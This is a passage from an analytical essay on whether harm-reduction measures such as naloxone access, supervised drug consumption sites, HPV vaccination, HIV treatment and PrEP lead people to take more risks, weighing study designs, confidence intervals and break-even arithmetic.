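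Cai and Zychlinski estimate that opioid use in the US spreads fast enough to meet the first condition, but that overdoses are too rare and naloxone too effective to meet the others. Full access was best in all four versions of the model, including one that combined social spread with extra risk-taking. Stronger drugs such as carfentanil, which is about 100 times as potent as fentanyl, could change this result. If overdoses became nine times as common and 70% of them were fatal despite naloxone, no public access would be best in the version with social spread but no extra risk-taking.

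That recommendation depends on the model's only objective, which is to minimise long-run overdose deaths. The model gives no weight to the years of life that a rescued person gains. Withholding naloxone can lower the modelled death toll because users die sooner and have less time to introduce others to the drug. In some scenarios, full access leads to fewer deaths in the long run even though naloxone makes each user more likely to die, because the extra deaths slow the spread of addiction. Few health officials would accept either effect as a reason for their policy.

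## Supervised drug consumption sites

Naloxone can't help someone who overdoses alone, but at a supervised consumption site trained staff are always there to give it. They also supply sterile equipment for the drugs that clients bring. Vancouver's Insite, which opened in September 2003 as the first such site in North America, has nurses and an addictions counsellor.

Garipy, Prowse and colleagues (2025) report in *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* that Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024, with no deaths on the premises. In the break-even formula, *s* is therefore close to 1 for fatal overdoses inside a site. Extra drug use there would kill almost nobody, so only drug use elsewhere could fully offset the benefit.

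Opponents make several predictions, which need separate tests. Former users might relapse, and current users might put off quitting, because a site makes drug use more comfortable. Dealers and users might move into the neighbourhood, bringing crime and driving away shoppers. Clients might take more drugs, or stronger ones, while staff are watching. The World Federation Against Drugs claimed in a 2021 statement, which appears in the Dalgarno Institute's *Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure*, that injecting rooms had become places where people feel able to experiment "safely" with different drugs.

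### Relapse, quitting and treatment in Vancouver

*Impact of a medically supervised safer injection facility on community drug use* (Kerr, Stoltz and colleagues, 2006) tested the predictions about relapse and quitting. It used a long-running study's interviews, conducted every six months, with people in Vancouver who injected drugs. It compared each person's drug use in the first and second halves of the year before March 2003, then did the same for the following year. Insite opened halfway through that second year. If the site encouraged drug use, more people should have relapsed and fewer should have stopped in the second year.

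| Change during the year | Year before | Year Insite opened |
|---|---|---|
| Former injectors who relapsed | 29 of 174 (17%) | 41 of 201 (20%) |
| Injectors who stopped | 68 of 404 (17%) | 51 of 348 (15%) |
| People who started methadone treatment | 24 of 216 (11%) | 22 of 302 (7%) |
| People who started binge drug use | 63 of 468 (13%) | 33 of 434 (8%) |
| People who started smoking crack | 47 of 225 (21%) | 52 of 181 (29%) |

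Kerr and colleagues concluded that the site had not worsened local drug use. But relapse rose, while stopping and methadone treatment fell, as opponents had predicted. Because many of the same people appeared in both years, the researchers did not use a formal significance test. They decided in advance to treat any change of more than 5 percentage points as substantial. They described this threshold as low, but with a relapse rate of 17%, a rise of 5 points would mean almost a third more relapses.

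The changes are small enough to be due to chance. The rise in relapse comes to seven or eight people. If we ignore the overlap between the two years, the confidence interval for relapse runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 12.

Kerr and colleagues also took the fall in binge drug use as a sign that the site had not caused risk compensation, but they doubted that it had anything to do with the rise in crack smoking. Their doubt was reasonable, since Insite did not allow smoking. Still, both changes were measured by the same comparison of one year with the next, so something other than the site could have caused either.

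The study's interviews took place before anyone had planned to use them for this purpose, so participants had no reason to slant their answers to protect the site. However, most of the injecting they reported happened outside the site. Garipy and colleagues cite an estimate that only 5% of injections in the surrounding neighbourhood, the Downtown Eastside, were supervised in the early 2000s. Even a large change in regular clients' behaviour might therefore have barely shown up in the data.

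Studies of clients avoid that dilution. In *Injection drug use cessation*, DeBeck, Kerr and colleagues (2011) followed a random sample of people recruited inside Insite and measured the time until they entered treatment and the time until they had gone at least six months without injecting. Research on supervised sites has generally found that frequent clients are more likely than others to start treatment. This doesn't fit well with the idea that sites keep people out of treatment, and on-site counsellors are an obvious possible explanation. But, as with needle exchanges, people who already want help may visit more often.

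Like the Anchorage trial of needle exchange, these studies can't show whether a site leads other people to start using drugs, which would be very hard to measure from a few sites. If Insite had led ten teenagers in Vancouver to try heroin, no survey of the city's young people would have been large enough to detect the increase.

### Taking more risks inside a site

Clients feel safer in a site. All the participants interviewed for *Client experiences using a new supervised consumption service in Sudbury, Ontario* said so, and 16 of them (80%) were afraid of overdosing. Feeling safer need not lead clients to take larger doses. In *Harm reduction among injecting drug users*, an older European review, Kimber, Palmateer and colleagues found sufficient evidence that consumption rooms reduce self-reported risky injecting.

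Changes in the strength of street drugs may explain the high numbers of overdoses inside sites that opponents sometimes point to. *Using health service data to understand unregulated toxic drug deaths in Alberta* reports that the share of visits to the Calgary site that ended in an overdose rose and fell with the number of drug deaths citywide (a correlation of 0.78). A change in drug strength would explain both, whereas feeling protected by staff could not explain the deaths elsewhere in Calgary. The correlation doesn't rule out some extra risk-taking at the site as well.

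### Overdose deaths near a site and across a city

Marshall and colleagues (2011) found that the rate of fatal overdoses within 500 metres of Insite fell by 35% after the site opened, according to *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of earlier reviews. The rate did not clearly fall further away. If the site had drawn many users to the area and made them reckless, one would expect more deaths nearby.

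The same review rates the certainty of the evidence on supervised sites as low or very low. Before Insite opened, the rate was about 254 deaths per 100,000 people a year, with a confidence interval from 187 to 320, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Police had also cracked down on the local drug market shortly before the opening. If the crackdown pushed users into other parts of the city, some deaths would have moved with them and would have been hard to notice across a large area.

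Findings on the Sydney site, which opened in 2001, depend heavily on the comparison used. The review of reviews reports that deaths near the site fell from four a month to one, but Garipy and colleagues say that the Sydney evaluation found no change in local overdose deaths. The findings probably differ because the Australian heroin supply collapsed at about the time the site opened, so deaths also fell in places without a site.

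Garipy and colleagues looked for studies of whole populations since 2016, by which time fentanyl had made the overdose crisis much worse. They found six, all Canadian, and only two had a comparison group. One of these two, *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites* (Panagiotoglou, 2022), covers British Columbia, where 25 sites opened in 14 of the province's 89 health areas between 2015 and 2017. Panagiotoglou matched those areas with similar ones that had no site and found no significant difference in the trend in opioid deaths, but had to exclude the Downtown Eastside because no other area in the province was similar enough.

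The other controlled study, of Ontario, also found no effect across the province, although deaths appeared to fall in London and Thunder Bay. A Toronto study had no comparison group and compared only three months of 2017 with the same three months of 2019. It found that overdose deaths fell by 67% within 500 metres of a site and by 24% farther away, but the second decrease was not statistically significant.

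The Ontario government has cited the lack of a province-wide effect as a reason to close sites. Future of Good's *Ontario is closing its supervised consumption sites, calling them a failure* accepts that the two provincial studies found no effect, but suggests that the sites handled too little drug use to produce one. Garipy and colleagues cite an estimate that the sites covered less than 1% of the occasions when people in Ontario were at risk. If the sites prevented every death on their premises and handled 1% of drug use, deaths across the province would fall by about 1%, which no study of this kind could detect.

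The same arithmetic makes it impossible to rule out a small offset. If sites handle 1% of drug use, a rise of about 1% in drug use elsewhere would cancel their benefit. In the Downtown Eastside, where sites handle 5%, the rise would have to be about 5%. If deaths in a province don't change, its sites might be saving a few lives without encouraging anyone to use drugs, or a small offset might be cancelling their small benefit.

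The margin is much wider for the clients themselves. If a woman who injects ten times a week moves five of those injections to a site where nobody dies, her risk of death halves. To return to her old level of risk, she would have to inject five more times a week elsewhere, a 50% increase in her drug use. Nothing in the Vancouver studies suggests an increase that large.

### Crime and dealing

*Impact of a medically supervised safer injecting facility on drug dealing* (Wood, Tyndall and colleagues, 2006) compared police charges in the Downtown Eastside in the year before Insite opened and the year after. The monthly average for drug trafficking went from 124 to 116, and for assault and robbery from 174 to 180. Neither change was statistically significant. Thefts of and from vehicles fell from 302 to 227, but Wood and colleagues warn against crediting the site for this.

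The trafficking result is weaker than it looks. Wood and colleagues attribute the small decline to a spike in charges that the police crackdown produced in the earlier year. The monthly figures also vary so much that the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 60% to a rise of nearly 50%. The study could therefore have missed dealers moving in.

The paper's dates also look wrong. It gives the "before" year as October 2003 to September 2004, when the site was already open. This is probably a misprint, since the crackdown that shows up in that year's data began in the spring of 2003. If the dates were right, the study would be comparing two years when the site was open, and it couldn't show the effect of opening it.

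Wood and colleagues left out charges for possession because police sometimes escorted drug users to Insite instead of arresting them. They report that the Sydney evaluation found no increase in the proportion of offences for drug use or supply. An earlier Vancouver study found less public drug use and fewer discarded syringes after Insite opened.

A change in police records also affected a newer study of crime near Toronto's sites, but in the opposite direction. In 2018 the police adopted a more victim-centred definition of a confirmed crime, which led to more reports, according to McGill Health e-News' *Do supervised consumption sites bring increased crime*. This would tend to make the sites look worse, so it can't explain why the researchers found little support for the idea that the sites increase crime.

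### Businesses near the New York sites

The first two officially recognised sites in the United States opened on 30 November 2021 in the New York neighbourhoods of East Harlem and Washington Heights. *Overdose Prevention Centers and Neighborhood Commercial Activity in New York City*, by Allen, Basaraba and colleagues, reports that early research found no increase in neighbourhood crime or disorder, and that some of it found less drug-related crime. That last finding is ambiguous, because police may arrest fewer people near a site to avoid scaring away its clients.

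Allen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sites drove away customers. They used phone-location data to count visits to businesses within a ten-minute walk, and card payments to measure spending. Spending was falling across the city, so they compared the two neighbourhoods with areas around 16 needle exchanges without a consumption room and about 40 clinics that treat opioid addiction. They weighted these areas so that their combined average closely matched each neighbourhood before the opening. This technique, called a synthetic control, is useful when only one or two places adopt a policy.

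The figures below are for a typical business over two weeks. The intervals are approximate and based on the standard errors.

| Outcome | Businesses | Level before | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, East Harlem | 11 | $205 | −$22 | −$101 to +$57 |
| Spending, Washington Heights | 21 | $279 | +$15 | −$58 to +$88 |
| Visits, East Harlem | 156 | 61.5 | +1.3 | −9.3 to +11.9 |
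| Visits, Washington Heights | 159 | 52 | +0.4 | −6.5 to +7.4 |

Allen and colleagues write that their results "counter political rhetoric" about economic decline. The figures for visits are somewhat reassuring, because they make a fall of more than about 15% unlikely in either neighbourhood. The figures for spending are much less reassuring, because in East Harlem they come from only 11 businesses and the interval includes a fall in spending of about half.

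The study also covers only the first six months, and both sites opened inside existing needle exchanges. People put off by a needle exchange had probably stopped shopping nearby before the study began. A new site on a street with no drug services could have a larger effect.

### A retracted meta-analysis

In 2018, the criminologists Tom May, Trevor Bennett and Katy Holloway published a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) that found little benefit from supervised sites. Opponents could cite it as the best summary of the evidence, but the journal later retracted it because of problems with its method, including pooling very different outcomes in a single measure.

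Combining results for different outcomes can be misleading. Suppose a site cuts overdose deaths by 30% and has no effect on theft. Thefts are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure the effect on theft more precisely, say with a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for deaths. The usual method weights each result by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Theft then gets nine times the weight of deaths, and the pooled result is a fall of 3%. This figure describes neither outcome, and a reader might take it to mean that the site hardly works.

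Pooling could also hide a harm. If a site reduced needle sharing but led more people to relapse, the two effects could average out to zero. For some outcomes, such as ambulance calls, it isn't clear whether an increase is good or bad. The retraction removes one reason to think the sites don't work, without providing evidence that they do.

### What happened after sites closed

Closures of consumption sites, like those of needle exchanges, can test whether removing a safeguard reduces risky behaviour. In December 2024 Ontario banned sites within 200 metres of schools and childcare centres, leaving 10 of the province's 17 sites facing closure, according to Filter. Four sites in Toronto had closed by the end of March 2025.

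Overdoses soon rose at the city's drop-in centres, which serve people who are homeless or isolated. In June they were 288% higher than a year earlier, according to CP24's *Overdoses at Toronto drop-in centres have spiked* (2025), which took its figures from a network of more than 50 centres and other agencies. An earlier version of the report gives increases of 75% in April and 175% in May. The network's manager said monthly overdoses had risen from fewer than 10 before the closures to the high 60s.

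The rise suggests that many people kept using drugs after the sites closed and overdosed in drop-in centres instead. It doesn't show whether they used more or less than before. To find out, one would need to count overdoses everywhere, including the sites, drop-in centres and private homes. If a site had handled 100 overdoses a month, and closing it added 60 at drop-in centres and none elsewhere, the total would have fallen, even though the drop-in centres had good reason to be alarmed.

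Nine of the closed Ontario sites also became treatment hubs for homelessness and addiction, with much more government money, which could itself affect the number of overdoses. Ontario closed more sites in 2026 by withdrawing their funding, including one in St. Catharines on 12 June. The Pointer's *The closure of Niagara’s safe consumption and treatment site causes immediate impacts* (2026) reported more overdoses and ambulance calls there within a month, which is too short a time to tell a trend from a temporary rise.

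Alberta has produced the only detailed study of a closure. The site in Red Deer, a small city, closed on 31 March 2025. Over the next nine months, ambulances responded to 263 opioid-related events, compared with 124 in the same months of 2024, according to the Red Deer Advocate's *Red Deer EMS calls for opioid responses rose drastically after OPS closed* (2026). Part of the increase may be overdoses that site staff would previously have treated. But carfentanil also became much more common in Red Deer, where it was found in 4% of people who died from drugs in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

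Day, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) followed 381 people who had used the Red Deer site and compared them with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge, which was still open. They found no significant change in emergency department visits, opioid-related ambulance calls or deaths, but the weekly number of former Red Deer clients in hospital increased. Global News reports that the Canadian Centre of Recovery Excellence, which led the study, presented it as showing that the closure had not increased deaths.

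The study is too small to support that claim. According to the Ontario Drug Policy Research Network's *Critical Appraisal of “Healthcare utilization and mortality after overdose prevention site closure”* (2026), the study could reliably detect a change in ambulance calls only if they almost doubled. Only 11 people died in the 26 weeks before and after the closure. If four had died before and seven after, the 75% rise would still be well within the range of chance. The appraisal also notes that the study counted deaths from all causes and did not report overdose deaths separately.

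City Journal, an American magazine, argues that the result is even more notable because carfentanil should have made the closure deadlier. That would be a good argument if the study had shown that deaths stayed level, but 11 deaths are too few to show this.

The finding about treatment bears on whether sites keep people from quitting. Before the government announced the closure, 9.9% of the Red Deer clients were getting medicine for opioid addiction, such as methadone, in a given week. After the closure, 16.1% were, according to CATIE, a Canadian health-information organisation. In Lethbridge, the share rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. The increase in Red Deer was 3.8 percentage points larger, a difference of about 14 people.

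A few of them may have sought treatment because they were losing the site. But a mobile addiction clinic opened in the same parking lot in December 2024, between the announcement and the closure. Lethbridge got nothing similar. The number in treatment rose while the site was still open and slipped after it closed. That pattern fits the clinic's arrival better than the loss of the site.

ODPRN also objects that the Canadian Centre of Recovery Excellence is an agency of the Alberta government, which had closed the site, and that the paper did not disclose that its lead author had been paid to testify for Ontario in a court case over that province's site closures. These are reasons to check the work closely, but the small numbers would be a problem no matter who did it.

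Nobody appears to have published a study of crime or public drug use after the closures in either province. More sites have since closed, including the only ones in Calgary and Lethbridge on 30 June 2026, which left three in Alberta (Patterson, 2026, *Calgary, Lethbridge supervised consumption sites close, province shifts to treatment*).

Researchers will find it hard to learn much from Lethbridge's overdose prevention site. Overdose deaths in the area fell about 90% while the site was open, from 117 in 2023 to 11 in 2025, according to CTV News' *Alberta shutting down Lethbridge's overdose prevention site*. A provincial minister cited the fall as proof that "the system is working" when he announced the closure. Whatever caused the fall had a far larger effect than the site's three booths could plausibly have had in either direction.

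## HPV vaccination, HIV treatment and PrEP

Opponents of some sexual-health programmes make much the same prediction as opponents of consumption sites. They say that if medicine makes sex safer, people will have more partners and use fewer condoms. Researchers often call this behavioural disinhibition. People have raised this concern about vaccination against HPV (human papillomavirus), a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer and genital warts. They have also raised it about treatment for people with HIV and about PrEP, which protects people without HIV from getting it.

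None of the three prevents pregnancy, gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis. In the break-even formula, *s* may be large for the infection the medicine targets, but it is zero for these other outcomes, just as clean needles do not prevent overdoses.

### Girls who had the HPV vaccine

HPV vaccination works best before people become sexually active, so governments offer it to girls of about 11 to 13. Some parents feared that it would encourage their daughters to have sex, or make them think they were protected against every infection. This fear can do damage even if it is wrong, because it is a major reason parents refuse the vaccine.

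Bednarczyk, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Sexual Activity–Related Outcomes After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination of 11- to 12-Year-Olds*, were the first to look for an effect in medical records instead of asking girls about their sex lives. They followed 1,398 girls in a health plan in the US state of Georgia for up to three years. Of these, 493 had received at least one dose of HPV vaccine and 905 had received only other recommended vaccines. They counted any pregnancy or pregnancy test, any test for or diagnosis of a sexually transmitted infection, and any advice about contraception.

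The vaccinated girls had these outcomes at 1.29 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.80). According to Emory University's *Study finds no connection between HPV vaccine and increased sexual activity* (2012), the lead author described the rates as "very similar". That understates a 29% difference, and the interval includes a rise of 80%. But most of the outcomes were tests and advice, and only eight girls had an infection or a positive pregnancy test. Families that see the doctor often are more likely to get both the vaccine and the advice. The researchers adjusted for how much care the girls sought, but this may not have fully removed the effect.

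Jena and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females*, had far more data. They counted American insurance claims for chlamydia, gonorrhoea, herpes, HIV and syphilis among girls aged 12 to 18 from 2005 to 2010.

| Girls with an infection, per 1,000 | Year before vaccination | Year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
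| Vaccinated (21,610 girls) | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| Not vaccinated (186,501 girls of matching ages) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The vaccinated girls had more infections than the unvaccinated girls even before vaccination, so comparing the groups only in the year afterwards would make it look as if the vaccine had raised the odds of infection by half. According to the medical news site Consultant360, the researchers suggested that some of the vaccinated girls may have started having sex earlier, and that their parents or doctors recommended the vaccine for that reason. As the girls got older, infections rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups, with a difference-in-differences odds ratio of 1.05 (0.80 to 1.38).

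This result depends on comparing proportions. In absolute terms, infections rose by about 2.5 per 1,000 among the vaccinated girls and 1.4 per 1,000 among the others, a difference of roughly one per 1,000. Chance could easily explain that difference, since the interval around it runs from about −0.4 to +2.5. Proportions are probably the better comparison, because we would expect a larger absolute rise with age in a group that starts having sex earlier. Still, the study is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

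### The Ontario cut-off

Both studies compared girls who had the vaccine with girls who did not, so they had to account for whatever led some families to choose it. Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour*, avoided this problem by using the start of a free vaccination programme in Ontario, Canada. In September 2007 the province began offering the vaccine to girls in grade 8, mostly at school. Girls in the year above missed the programme and would have had to pay about $400. Eligibility for the free vaccine therefore depended on whether a girl was born before 1994.

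This is a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of an arbitrary cut-off. It is strong because no family chose its daughter's birth date with the vaccine in mind, so girls on the two sides should, on average, be alike in religion, confidence, strictness of upbringing and everything else that might affect both vaccination and sexual behaviour, including things nobody has measured. If the vaccine changes behaviour, pregnancies and infections should jump at the cut-off.

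The study covered 260,493 girls born between 1992 and 1995. About 51% of the eligible girls received all three doses in grades 8 and 9, compared with less than 1% of the ineligible girls. The study measured whether girls had a pregnancy or a sexually transmitted infection other than HPV between the start of grade 10 and March of grade 12, when they were about 14 to 17. In total, 15,441 girls (5.9%) did.

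A girl born in January is almost a year older than a girl born in December of the same school year, so at the same stage of school she has had longer to become sexually active. Girls born early in the year did have more pregnancies and infections, whether or not they were eligible. Smith and colleagues therefore compared girls born at the same time of year, and gave double weight to the birth years next to the cut-off. This makes the study a little less like random assignment than the simple description suggests, because it relies on nothing else having changed between one school year and the next. Smith and colleagues knew of no new sex education or other programme that had reached only the eligible girls.

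| Outcome | Effect of being eligible (relative risk) | Effect of being vaccinated (relative risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy or infection | 0.99 (0.93 to 1.06) | 0.96 (0.81 to 1.14) |
| Pregnancy | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.23) |
| Infection | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.03) | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.05) |

The intervals for vaccination are wider because only half of the eligible girls had all three doses, so the calculation scales up any effect and its uncertainty. The apparent fall in infections is probably a recording error, because doctors seem to have coded some genital warts, which the vaccine prevents, as "other venereal diseases". Smith and colleagues therefore think pregnancy is the better guide to behaviour.

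The estimated effect of vaccination was 0.6 fewer girls with a pregnancy or infection per 1,000, with an interval from 11 fewer to 9 more. This is the best evidence on the question, and the estimate is almost zero. But it can't exclude a rise of up to 14%, or 23% for pregnancy alone. It also doesn't measure behaviour directly, so girls could have had more sex but used contraception carefully enough to avoid both outcomes.

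Smith and colleagues also point out that people had often cited Bednarczyk's study as evidence of no effect, although it was small and its estimate suggested an increase. The Ontario result makes it more likely that this increase was due to chance or to the kind of family that chose the vaccine.

### Later evidence on HPV vaccination

Henschke, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates*, reviewed 225 studies for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They concluded with moderate certainty that the vaccine likely does not increase sexual activity. Only six of the studies address this question, and one is evidently the Ontario study, since it has the same 260,493 girls. The review is therefore more a judgement that the existing evidence is sound than a new test.

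It does show that girls vaccinated by the age of 16 had an 80% lower risk of cervical cancer (interval 56% to 91%). That figure comes from counting cancers, so it already includes the effect of any extra risks that vaccinated girls took. Any riskier behaviour therefore did not cancel the vaccine's main benefit, though it could still lead to pregnancy and other infections.

A Dutch study gives opponents slightly more support. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* surveyed girls aged 16 and 17 every six months for two years. Vaccinated girls had 1.19 times the odds of being sexually active, and the gap widened a little over time, as disinhibition would predict. They were also less likely to use condoms with a steady partner, which may partly be because more of them used contraceptives, and a girl on the pill has one less reason to use a condom. But they reported slightly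 fewer lifetime partners, and their higher use of alcohol and contraceptives suggests that the groups differed in ways that had little to do with the vaccine. Of the 19,939 girls invited, only 2,989 took part in the first round and 1,574 in the last, so I would put much more weight on the Ontario study.

### HIV treatment and the number of partners

HIV treatment is a harder case for defenders of safeguards. In 1996 doctors began using drug combinations called highly active antiretroviral therapy (HAART), which turned HIV from an almost always fatal infection into a chronic condition. In *HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior*, Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006) noticed that HIV deaths in the United States had fallen while new infections had risen, and argued that the treatment had caused both.

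To test this, the economists used differences between states in who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Where the rules are generous, more patients get treatment for reasons unrelated to their sex lives. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones would not work, because they also differ in health, income and much else. Cohen and Einav applied the same technique to seat-belt laws. In the HIV study, it would mislead if generous states also differed in sexual behaviour for some other reason.

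One study found that HIV treatment more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners. The researchers calculated that an increase of this size would raise HIV-negative people's risk of infection by at least 44%, and that it had probably left them worse off overall.

Lakdawalla and colleagues say that the treatment raised sexual activity by improving health and survival, so carelessness alone does not explain the doubling. A man who was dying in 1995 and well again in 1998 will have more partners in 1998, and hardly anyone would call that moral hazard. This resembles the survivor effect with naloxone. The risk to an HIV-negative partner is the same whatever the reason for the increase.

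How infectious the patients were does make a difference. If patients have twice as many partners, treatment reduces new infections only if it cuts the chance of infecting each partner by more than half. Later research found a much larger cut. *Impact of early antiretroviral treatment on sexual behaviour* (Lampe, Rodger and colleagues, 2019) cites a randomised trial from 2011 in which early treatment of the infected partner in a couple cut transmission to the other by 96%. With that much protection, doubling the number of partners would still leave infections 92% lower, and patients would need 25 times as many partners to cancel the benefit.

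Treatment in the late 1990s was harder to take than it is today and suppressed the virus less reliably, and patients who survived had more years in which to infect someone. The findings of Lakdawalla and colleagues, including the rise in infections, could therefore be right for that period but not for treatment today.

### How uninfected men responded

Treatment might also change the behaviour of people who have never taken it. If catching HIV no longer means dying of it, an uninfected man has less reason to use a condom. Chan, Hamilton and Papageorge (2016) modelled this in *Health, Risky Behaviour and the Value of Medical Innovation for Infectious Disease*. In their model, treatment lowered the "implicit price of risky sex" by making infection both less harmful and less likely, and men who were thinking ahead took more risks. The model also allows for other men's choices. As more men become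 willing to have risky sex, finding a partner gets easier, and the chance of infection changes for everybody.

The data came from 2,426 men whom researchers saw an average of 12 times between 1989 and 2002, according to *Why some people would pay for a drug* (2015), an account from Johns Hopkins University, where Papageorge worked. Doleac and Mukherjee summarise the result as more risky sex among both HIV-negative and HIV-positive men. The HIV-negative men's response is the clearest example of risk compensation in this area, because the treatment had not made them healthier.

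Chan and colleagues nevertheless found that uninfected men valued the treatment highly, almost as insurance. This seems to conflict with the claim by Lakdawalla and colleagues that uninfected people probably ended up worse off. Part of the reason is that Chan and colleagues also count the value of having a treatment available and the pleasure of sex that men would otherwise have avoided. Papageorge says that medical research often overlooks this pleasure. In the model, even men who already have HIV would value a vaccine that could do nothing for their own infection, because uninfected men would become more willing to sleep with them.

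I find this a useful correction to the usual method, which counts any offset as a loss. If someone knowingly gives up some safety for something they enjoy, the lost safety overstates the harm to them. But the conclusion depends on the model's assumption that men judged the risks sensibly and looked ahead, and it does not cover a partner who didn't know about the risk.

Two less detailed studies also link HIV treatment to riskier sex. *Risky Sexual Behavior, Testing and New HIV Treatments* (Mechoulan, 2006) uses data on a high-risk population in San Francisco from 1994 to 2002, and attributes a sharp rise in risky sex to the arrival of HAART in late 1996. People who got tested for HIV took more risks afterwards, while those who didn't took fewer. *Antiretroviral therapy perceived efficacy and risky sexual behaviors* uses surveys from Mozambique in 2007 and 2008, and finds that people reported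 taking more sexual risks when they believed that treatment worked better. This held for relatives of people with HIV and for members of comparison households. The San Francisco study rests largely on timing, and other things changed in the city over those eight years. The Mozambique study relies on self-reports, although it controls for fixed differences between individuals.

### Randomised trials of early treatment

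Lampe and colleagues could better separate the effect of treatment from other influences. In the START trial, doctors randomly assigned 4,684 people with HIV either to begin treatment at once or to wait until their immune system had weakened. There was no placebo, so participants knew whether they were on treatment. The researchers asked them about their sex lives over the previous two months. The figures below are shares of participants.

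| Behaviour in the previous two months | Immediate treatment | Deferred treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gay and bisexual men: sex without a condom with a partner not known to have HIV, after 12 months | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| The same, after 24 months | 16.3% | 14.8% |
| Heterosexual men and women: sex without a condom with a partner not known to have HIV, after 12 months | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| The same, after 24 months | 9.3% | 5.6% |
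| Gay and bisexual men: such sex while possibly infectious, after 12 months | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Heterosexual men and women: such sex while possibly infectious, after 12 months | 0.6% | 7.7% |

The gay and bisexual men behaved almost identically in the two groups. Among heterosexual participants, early treatment raised the share having this kind of sex after two years by 3.7 percentage points (interval 1.0 to 6.4), which is about two-thirds more than in the deferred group. The randomised trial therefore found an offset, but it was far too small to matter for HIV, because sex that could pass on the virus almost disappeared in the early-treatment group. The last two rows assume that a person whose treatment has suppressed the virus can't transmit it. Lampe and colleagues have good grounds for this, because three studies of couples found no transmission between partners when the virus was suppressed.

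START contradicts the 1990s studies less than it might seem to. Its participants were still fairly healthy when they joined, so treatment could not restore a sex life that illness had ended. Both groups also knew that treatment existed and that they would get it if they needed it. If the availability of treatment alone makes people less careful, it would have affected both groups equally. By the second year, 39% of the gay and bisexual men in the deferred group had already started treatment, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

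Two African trials found little sign of disinhibition either. In Côte d'Ivoire, *Decrease in sexual risk behaviours after early initiation of antiretroviral therapy* reports that risky behaviour fell by similar amounts whether or not people started treatment early. However, the trial's staff gave participants no specific information about treatment preventing transmission until 2012, and participants who didn't know about this protection couldn't have changed their behaviour in response to it.

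*No effect of test and treat on sexual behaviours at population level* reports a trial in rural South Africa that randomised whole communities and questioned all residents aged 16 or over, including those without HIV. This comes closer to testing the response that Chan and colleagues describe. By the end, women in the communities with immediate treatment were more likely to have used a condom the last time they had sex with a regular partner, the opposite of what disinhibition predicts. But the comparison communities also had treatment, with a later start, so this trial too tests the effect of starting treatment earlier, not of introducing it.

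### PrEP in a blinded trial and an open one

PrEP should be the most likely of these medicines to change behaviour, because people choose to take the pill, often every day, and so are almost certainly aware that it protects them.

The iPrEx trial, published in 2010, gave 2,499 men and transgender women who had sex with men either PrEP or a placebo. There were 36 new HIV infections in the PrEP group and 64 in the placebo group, a reduction of 44%. Participants in both groups reported fewer partners and more condom use as the trial went on, with no difference between the groups. The trial was a poor test of risk compensation, although supporters of PrEP found this result reassuring. Participants didn't know which pill they were taking, staff were advising everyone to use condoms, and nobody yet knew whether the drug worked.

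PROUD, an English trial published in 2015, randomly assigned 544 gay and bisexual men and transgender women to start PrEP immediately or after a year. Participants knew whether they were taking it. Three people in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group. The rates were 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 people per year, a reduction of 86% (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%).

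Some participants may have become less careful. After a year, 21% of the immediate group and 12% of the deferred group reported receptive anal sex without a condom with at least ten partners. The groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate increase.

The table shows how much condomless sex would have to increase to cancel PrEP's benefit if the drug cut the risk of HIV per act by 86%.

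| Rise in condomless sex | Change in HIV infections |
|---|---|
| None | −86% |
| 50% | −79% |
| 100% | −72% |
| 300% | −44% |
| 614% | None |

Condom use can therefore fall a long way while HIV infections fall too. If anything, the table is too pessimistic, because participants in PROUD knew they were taking PrEP, so the 86% reduction in infections already includes the effect of any change in their behaviour. If condomless sex had risen by half during the trial, the drug would have needed to cut the risk per act by about 91% to produce the same result. Even if the reduction were only 64%, the bottom of the confidence interval, condomless sex would have to rise by 178% to cancel out the benefit.

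PrEP is much less effective for people who skip their pills. Many participants in iPrEx did, which helps explain why it reduced HIV infections by only 44%. At that level, a 79% rise in exposure to HIV would cancel the benefit. Someone who has stopped using condoms and often forgets the pill could be at greater risk than before, particularly if they believe they are protected.

PROUD enrolled only people who had recently had anal sex without a condom, so its participants had less room than most to become less cautious. The trial therefore could not show whether PrEP would lead a man who always used condoms to stop using them. The Anchorage needle-exchange trial has a similar limit.

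### Why testing raises recorded infections

Critics of PrEP often point to high rates of gonorrhoea, chlamydia and syphilis among its users. These rates are hard to interpret because clinics usually test PrEP users every three months. Many of these infections cause no symptoms, so people who aren't tested may never know they have them.

Suppose that 100 men catch 40 symptomless infections a year between them, and that each infection lasts three months. If each man takes one test a year, on a random day, the clinic will find about 10 of the infections, because each is present for only a quarter of the year. If each man takes a test every three months, the clinic will find all 40. Recorded infections will have quadrupled even though the men's sexual behaviour has not changed.

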